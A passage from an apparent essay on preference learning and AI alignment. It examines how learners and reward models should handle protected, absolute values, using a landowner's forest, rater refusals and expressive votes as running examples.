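Nearly all the accuracy figures above come from predicting more choices of the same kind, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of choice. In the tests with simulated firefighters, one algorithm learned only from a fixed set of comparisons and predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences in the test set. Another, which kept requesting comparisons as it learned to act, predicted 92.2%. But the first algorithm was useless in practice. When each learned reward guided behaviour, the largest loss relative to the best policies was about 45 for the first algorithm and 0.7 for the second.

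Suppose the landowner has refused 100 cash offers, so the company offers him a trade instead. If he lets it cut down his forest, it will buy and permanently protect a forest ten times as large that is about to be felled.

| Method | Prediction | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, with or without cut-offs | Probably refuses | A default, since no earlier offer saved trees elsewhere |
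| Several priorities | Accepts, refuses or cannot decide | Whether "keep forests standing" outweighs "do not fell them myself" |
| Learned constraint | Refuses or accepts | Whether the limit is on felling or on the total area lost |
| Named values | Accepts | Experts having defined conservation by the area saved |
| Stated reasons | Follows what he said | Whether he meant it, and had thought of such a case |

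His 100 refusals do not settle any of these. Selling for cash meant both that forest would be lost and that he would be the one who allowed it. Both concerns therefore always favored refusing, and the learner could estimate at most their combined strength. The constraint learner has the same problem in another form. The single-score model may turn out to be right, but only because the weight on trees saved elsewhere starts at zero and nothing in the data has changed it.

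Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people with protected values would accept a swap like this one. When Baron and Leshner's participants found exceptions to their absolute claims, most were trades within one kind of good, as this swap is. But in Ritov and Baron's dam question, people with protected values were more reluctant than others to make such a trade. A learner whose only information is that the landowner holds a protected value should be quite uncertain whether the landowner would accept.

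Stated reasons have the best chance on this test, because a reason can apply to cases that the choices didn't cover. The landowner could have turned down the cash by saying "I won't be the man who cut it down" or "there's so little forest left", and these reasons predict different answers to the swap. Even if he gave the first, he may never have imagined a deal that saved ten times as many trees.

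The several-priorities model has a different advantage, which is that a learner using it can detect gaps in its information. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learner chose each question by how much the possible answers would reduce its uncertainty about the weights. A learner that tracked both of the landowner's priorities would detect that they conflicted over the swap and ask him before acting. It would have to word the question carefully, since his answer may depend on the question's format, as it did for Bartels and Medin's students.

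## Whether a learner should honour these motives or correct them

If the learner asks the landowner about the swap and he still refuses, it has learned more about what he wants, but not whether to respect the refusal or try to talk him out of it. Research on aligning AI systems with human values rarely addresses this question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers in the field and finds that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. If a value is simply whatever a person prefers, the landowner's preference cannot be a mistake for the learner to correct.

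### The case for correction

Baron and Leshner think many absolute refusals are mistakes. They describe values as standards for judging states of affairs, which people construct by thinking, much as they construct concepts. Someone can therefore construct a value badly, for instance by never looking for exceptions to it.

Baron and Leshner want public policy to follow the values people hold on reflection, so they propose a kind of "cognitive therapy". An interviewer would ask the person for counterexamples, have them imagine two protected values in conflict, and ask about small harms and tiny risks. Once someone accepts a small trade, the interviewer can extrapolate to larger ones. If a landowner with 10,000 trees would let one go for $500, the interviewer would value the forest at $5 million. Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would accept such extrapolation. The landowner has a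 good reason to reject it, since he would still have a forest after losing one tree but not after losing all 10,000.

They also suggest asking people to consider a loss apart from the act that caused it, for instance by imagining that it happened naturally. This would help if the landowner had overstated how much he cares about trees. But if his rule is that he must not fell the forest himself, the rule doesn't apply to a forest lost to lightning. The interviewer would get a finite number and might wrongly conclude that he no longer held an absolute value.

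Reflection can also support an absolute rule. Baron and Leshner mention an argument from utilitarian philosophers, who judge acts by the total good they do. It holds that people should follow some rules without exception because they are bad at recognising real exceptions. Most political terrorists believed they were serving the greater good, and in hindsight essentially none of them were right, so it is better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems justified. A landowner who knows that money clouds his judgement could reason the same way. He might tell the company never to ask about felling the forest, even if he agrees that a cure for malaria would justify it.

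Baron and Leshner therefore give a good reason to ask people to reconsider, but much less reason to overrule someone who has reconsidered and still refuses, because on their account his considered judgement is his value. A learner that corrected him based on his behaviour, without first asking him to reconsider, would have even less justification, since behaviour alone cannot show whether a choice reflects a value or a bias.

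### Refusing to name a price

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson denies that a refusal to trade needs correcting. Baron and Leshner quote her objection, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), that cost-benefit analysis ignores how people may value endangered species as "unique and irreplaceable higher goods". In her view, norms against certain trades are part of valuing such things properly.

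*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) sets out the theory behind this. According to Anderson, calling something good roughly means that it is rational to take a favourable attitude towards it, such as love, awe or respect. Anderson also holds that a comparison of two goods is true or false only if making it would serve some practical purpose. If there is no good reason to compare a forest with a sum of money, the forest is not worth more than the money, less than it, or the same. In that case, the landowner who won't name his price has no hidden price, and a learner that estimates one has invented it.

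Chang replies that almost any comparison has a use somewhere. The judge of a youth art contest may have to rank a piece of bad verse against subway graffiti, even though the comparison seems silly. Similarly, a government with a conservation budget needs to compare forests with money, though the landowner may never need to.

Chang also argues that refusing a trade does not show that the goods are incomparable. Her example is a billionaire who offers her $1 million to end a friendship. Joseph Raz holds that a real friend would refuse indignantly, and would have to believe that friendship and money cannot be compared. Chang finds this hard to accept, because a friend can surely think a friendship is worth more than a dollar. And if friendship and money are incomparable, neither can measure the other, so believing this expresses no special regard for friendship. People who call a friendship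 "incomparable" probably mean that it is far better than money, perhaps so much better that no sum could equal it.

Chang seems right about comparison, but much of Anderson's practical advice still holds. If valuing a forest properly includes not putting it up for sale, a learner that keeps pressing the landowner for a price is asking him to do something he considers wrong. He might still make choices that indirectly lead to the loss of the forest. Raz points out that many people who would never take cash to end a friendship will move far away for a better-paid job. If the landowner moved to the city for $20,000 more a year and left his trees to a beetle infestation, an inverse reinforcement learning system might infer a price for them. In Raz's view, moving away and selling have different meanings, so the move would not show that the landowner was willing to sell.

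On Anderson's view, a refusal should be honoured only if the attitude behind it survives rational reflection. That test also applies to a landowner who absolutely refuses to sell to a buyer of another religion. Anderson and Baron both rely on reflection, but they disagree about whether it can properly end in a refusal to compare.

### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents do not have to maximise expected utility, so a learner does not have to fit people's values to a utility function. The paper concentrates on completeness, which has its own money-pump argument. Suppose the landowner cannot rank his forest against a larger reserve elsewhere. He swaps the forest for the reserve, then swaps the reserve for his old forest with ten acres missing, which he cannot rank against the reserve either. He has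 lost ten acres and gained nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Thornley, which Petersen later formalised. The landowner can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one he has already turned down. Since he has already given up the whole forest, he would refuse the smaller one.

This reply defends a person with no settled view, but a landowner who refuses every risk can rank all his options. He breaks the continuity axiom instead. The defence of continuity that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss assumes completeness, so it loses force as well. It is still doubtful whether he is reasonable to oppose an ambulance road because of a one-in-ten-million risk of fire. Expected utility theory could not settle that anyway because, as they stress, it gives little guidance on which basic preferences are acceptable.

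They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate norms suited to its role, and that the system follow those norms. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant admits that it is unsure of a person's values, does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, lets values change without manipulating them, and does not help to harm others. The landowner's assistant would tell him about the swap, point out that it saves ten times as many trees, and leave the decision to him. It would not accept on his behalf or keep raising the subject until he gave in. The voter's assistant would tell her what the tax would cost her and help her vote whichever way she chose.

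This works well for a private choice, but less well for a system that advises a planning authority, which cannot leave the decision to each resident.

A more ambitious proposal is to represent people's reasons explicitly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick models of value" that record why someone holds a value and how it relates to other values, and that distinguish lasting values from impulses, addictions and social pressure. Its main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but when asked what they would attend to in choosing a reply, they mentioned things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors.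 Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the method used these judgements to find the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations". The 89% figure is encouraging about the procedure, but it does not show that the interviews preserved absolute claims. A participant who cited the Bible may have meant that abortion is forbidden, and a concern for mentors is not a milder form of that belief. An interviewer might also turn "I won't be the man who cut it down" into "caring for the land", a value the swap would satisfy. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open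 question.

### What a rater's refusal counts as

Suppose a rater rejects every response that would help a company cut down old-growth forest, and says no benefit could change her mind. Whether a developer should use her answers depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to judge. InstructGPT's researchers described their work this way, and when choosing raters they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. Under the evidence model, raters tell the developer something it does not know, about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters have a right to a say because they represent the public, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks they have this right only if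 they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgements.

Each model implies a different ruling on her refusal:

| Model | What her refusal is | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A guess at the developer's own view | Overrule it unless the developer would also refuse at any price |
| Evidence about facts | Testimony about the harm felling does | Weigh it by how much she knows about forests |
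| Evidence about the community | One sample of public opinion | Record it as it stands, even if it seems unreasonable |
| Authority | A vote | Count it, even if the developer disagrees |

Her refusal is not very informative as testimony about facts, because she would give the same answer for one acre or a thousand. Baron and Leshner's questions might draw out what she knows. But if the developer wants to know what the public currently thinks, questioning her until she changes her mind makes her less typical of the public. If she serves as a representative, a developer that coaches her towards its own view undermines the independence that gave her authority. For the same reason, Coyne considers it inconsistent to mix authority and extension.

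Coyne recommends choosing the model to suit the question. The evidence model suits questions about factual accuracy and community standards of offensiveness, the authority model suits political controversies, and the extension model suits matters of style. Felling a forest raises several such questions at once, about how many species would die, how local people feel and what the policy should be. Coyne would give each question its own raters and instructions. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves it unclear whether they should answer as employees, experts or citizens. Separating the questions would clear up that confusion, but Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each answer counts.

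### One infinite value, or two

Suppose 100 people say how much extra tax they would pay to save a forest. Ninety-nine say $50, and one says that no sum would be too much. The average is then infinite, whatever the other 99 say. Baron and Leshner identify this problem and another that arises when people place infinite value on opposing outcomes. If one person places infinite value on keeping the forest and another on clearing it to feed a hungry town, both options are infinitely bad and averaging cannot rank them.

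The best-known theoretical argument for adding up utilities does not cover these people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that every person satisfies the expected-utility axioms, that the group's preferences do too, that people share the same beliefs, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

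U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Someone who refuses every risk to the forest has no single finite utility to put into this sum.

Giving each person a list of two utilities removes the infinities, but if we add up the lists with equal weights, a lone objector still decides the first entry, and the other 99 people matter only when that entry ties. With one absolutist on each side, the first entries cancel out and the choice depends on the second entries, so what happens to the forest could depend on who enjoys walking there.

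Reward modelling has the opposite fault, because each rater makes one pick per comparison no matter how strongly she feels. If 99 raters slightly prefer a response that recommends felling and one rejects it absolutely, the Bradley-Terry model scores that response far higher, just as it would if the one dissenter had clicked the wrong button.

A developer could measure strength of feeling but cap its weight, for instance by scaling each person's utilities from 0 for her worst option to 1 for her best. One objector can then no longer outweigh 99 people. But when there are only two options, every preference fills the whole scale, so a mild taste counts as much as a sacred duty. It might be fairer to give everyone 100 points to spread over many decisions. The objector could put all of hers on the forest and give up her say on everything else. She would have to choose between her protected values,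 as Baron and Leshner's participants readily did. The fixed total also discourages exaggeration, whereas under a plain average anyone can win by claiming an infinite value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly, but this brings back the first problem when people hold absolute values.

**Vetoes and rights.** They also suggest letting copyright holders veto the copying of their work by a language model, even if most users would enjoy the results. Such a veto does not depend on how strongly its holder claims to feel. It works well when it covers only a person's own work or land, because one landowner can keep his forest while his neighbour clears hers. But giving a veto to anyone with a protected value about forests would block almost every project. If one person could veto cutting down a forest and another could veto keeping it, the deadlock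 would favour the person who wanted to keep it, because the forest would stay as it was.

Rights seem especially suited to rules about one's own acts. A forester who believes he must not fell old trees only needs to be excused from felling them, and an employer can excuse many people at once, even if their rules conflict. But an exemption would not satisfy everyone, since absolute objectors in Lim and Baron's survey mostly agreed that people have a duty to try to stop the act they objected to.

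**Bargaining.** Each side in a negotiation can judge a deal by its own standards, so nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. But there may be no deal that two absolutists both prefer to having no deal. Ginges and colleagues found that adding money made matters worse, and their tests of symbolic concessions suggest that a mediator should look for something sacred that the other side could give up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if talks fail, each side can run its own AI system where this does little harm to others, and that systems can otherwise follow norms people would hypothetically agree to. The first solution cannot work for two sides disputing a single forest. The second requires judging what absolutists would accept after reflection, which is itself disputed.

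Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, considers replacing one-dimensional measures of costs and benefits with multi-dimensional ones. A report on the forest might then list species lost, food grown and residents opposed, without adding them up. This would keep the refusals visible, but an official would still have to decide.

Some cap on each person's influence over a forest that belongs to everybody looks unavoidable, because without one a single resident can decide for the whole town. The landowner, though, can have a right to keep his own forest without anyone measuring how much he cares about it.

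### The vote and its result

A system serving the voter who gets $12 of satisfaction from supporting a $1,000 tax could respect either her act of support or the result she voted for. It could respect the act by helping her vote yes or write a letter in support. Respecting the result would mean campaigning for the tax, or sending $1,000 of her money to the poor. By her own measure, helping her vote leaves her about $12 better off, while spending the money leaves her $988 worse off. She voted yes on the condition that her vote would probably not decide the outcome, and a system that treats the vote as an instruction removes that condition.

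Elections give effect to votes of this kind all the time, and few people would throw out a ballot because the voter enjoyed casting it. Coyne's distinction helps explain why. In an election, a voter's ballot counts as an exercise of authority, under rules she knows. An assistant that reads the same ballot as evidence of how she wants to spend her savings is using it for a purpose she never agreed to.

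Raters are somewhere in between, since they usually know that their answers will train a system. If most of them choose the response about the engineer's conscience because they want to take a stand against tobacco, the finished model may give that response to everyone, including raters who would rather have had the salary comparison. If the developer told them that they were setting a policy, the result has some claim to respect. If the developer only wanted to know which advice was useful, it would draw the wrong conclusion from their answers. A developer could ask raters separately which response they would want for themselves and which the system should give to people in general.

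A learner may also have reason to enact what people say when little depends on their answer, because a person with nothing to lose may judge more fairly. The voter's yes could reflect her real principle, and her no could come from temptation. Following Baron and Leshner, a learner could ask her to reflect, for example about whether she would want everybody who feels as she does to vote yes. Edelman and colleagues note that many people already reason this way. If she wants them all to vote yes even though the tax would then cost her $1,000, the result has her considered support. If she does not, the system should help her express support for the tax without enacting it.

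Edelman and colleagues are wary of expressive answers because a slogan such as "Family Values" may show only which political tribe someone belongs to. They are right that slogans are poor evidence about policy. But they also observe that people applaud a performance simply to express appreciation, and a vote for a tax to help the poor can have the same kind of value. A learner that filtered out this value as noise would lose something the voter cares about. It could instead attach the value to the act of voting and infer nothing from it about the tax.

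With identity-driven motives, it can also matter who performs the act. An assistant that learned the engineer's preferences might quietly delete every message from a tobacco firm. He would never work in the industry, which is the result he wants, but he would also lose the chance to turn down its offers. If he also values being someone who refuses them, the assistant should show him the messages.
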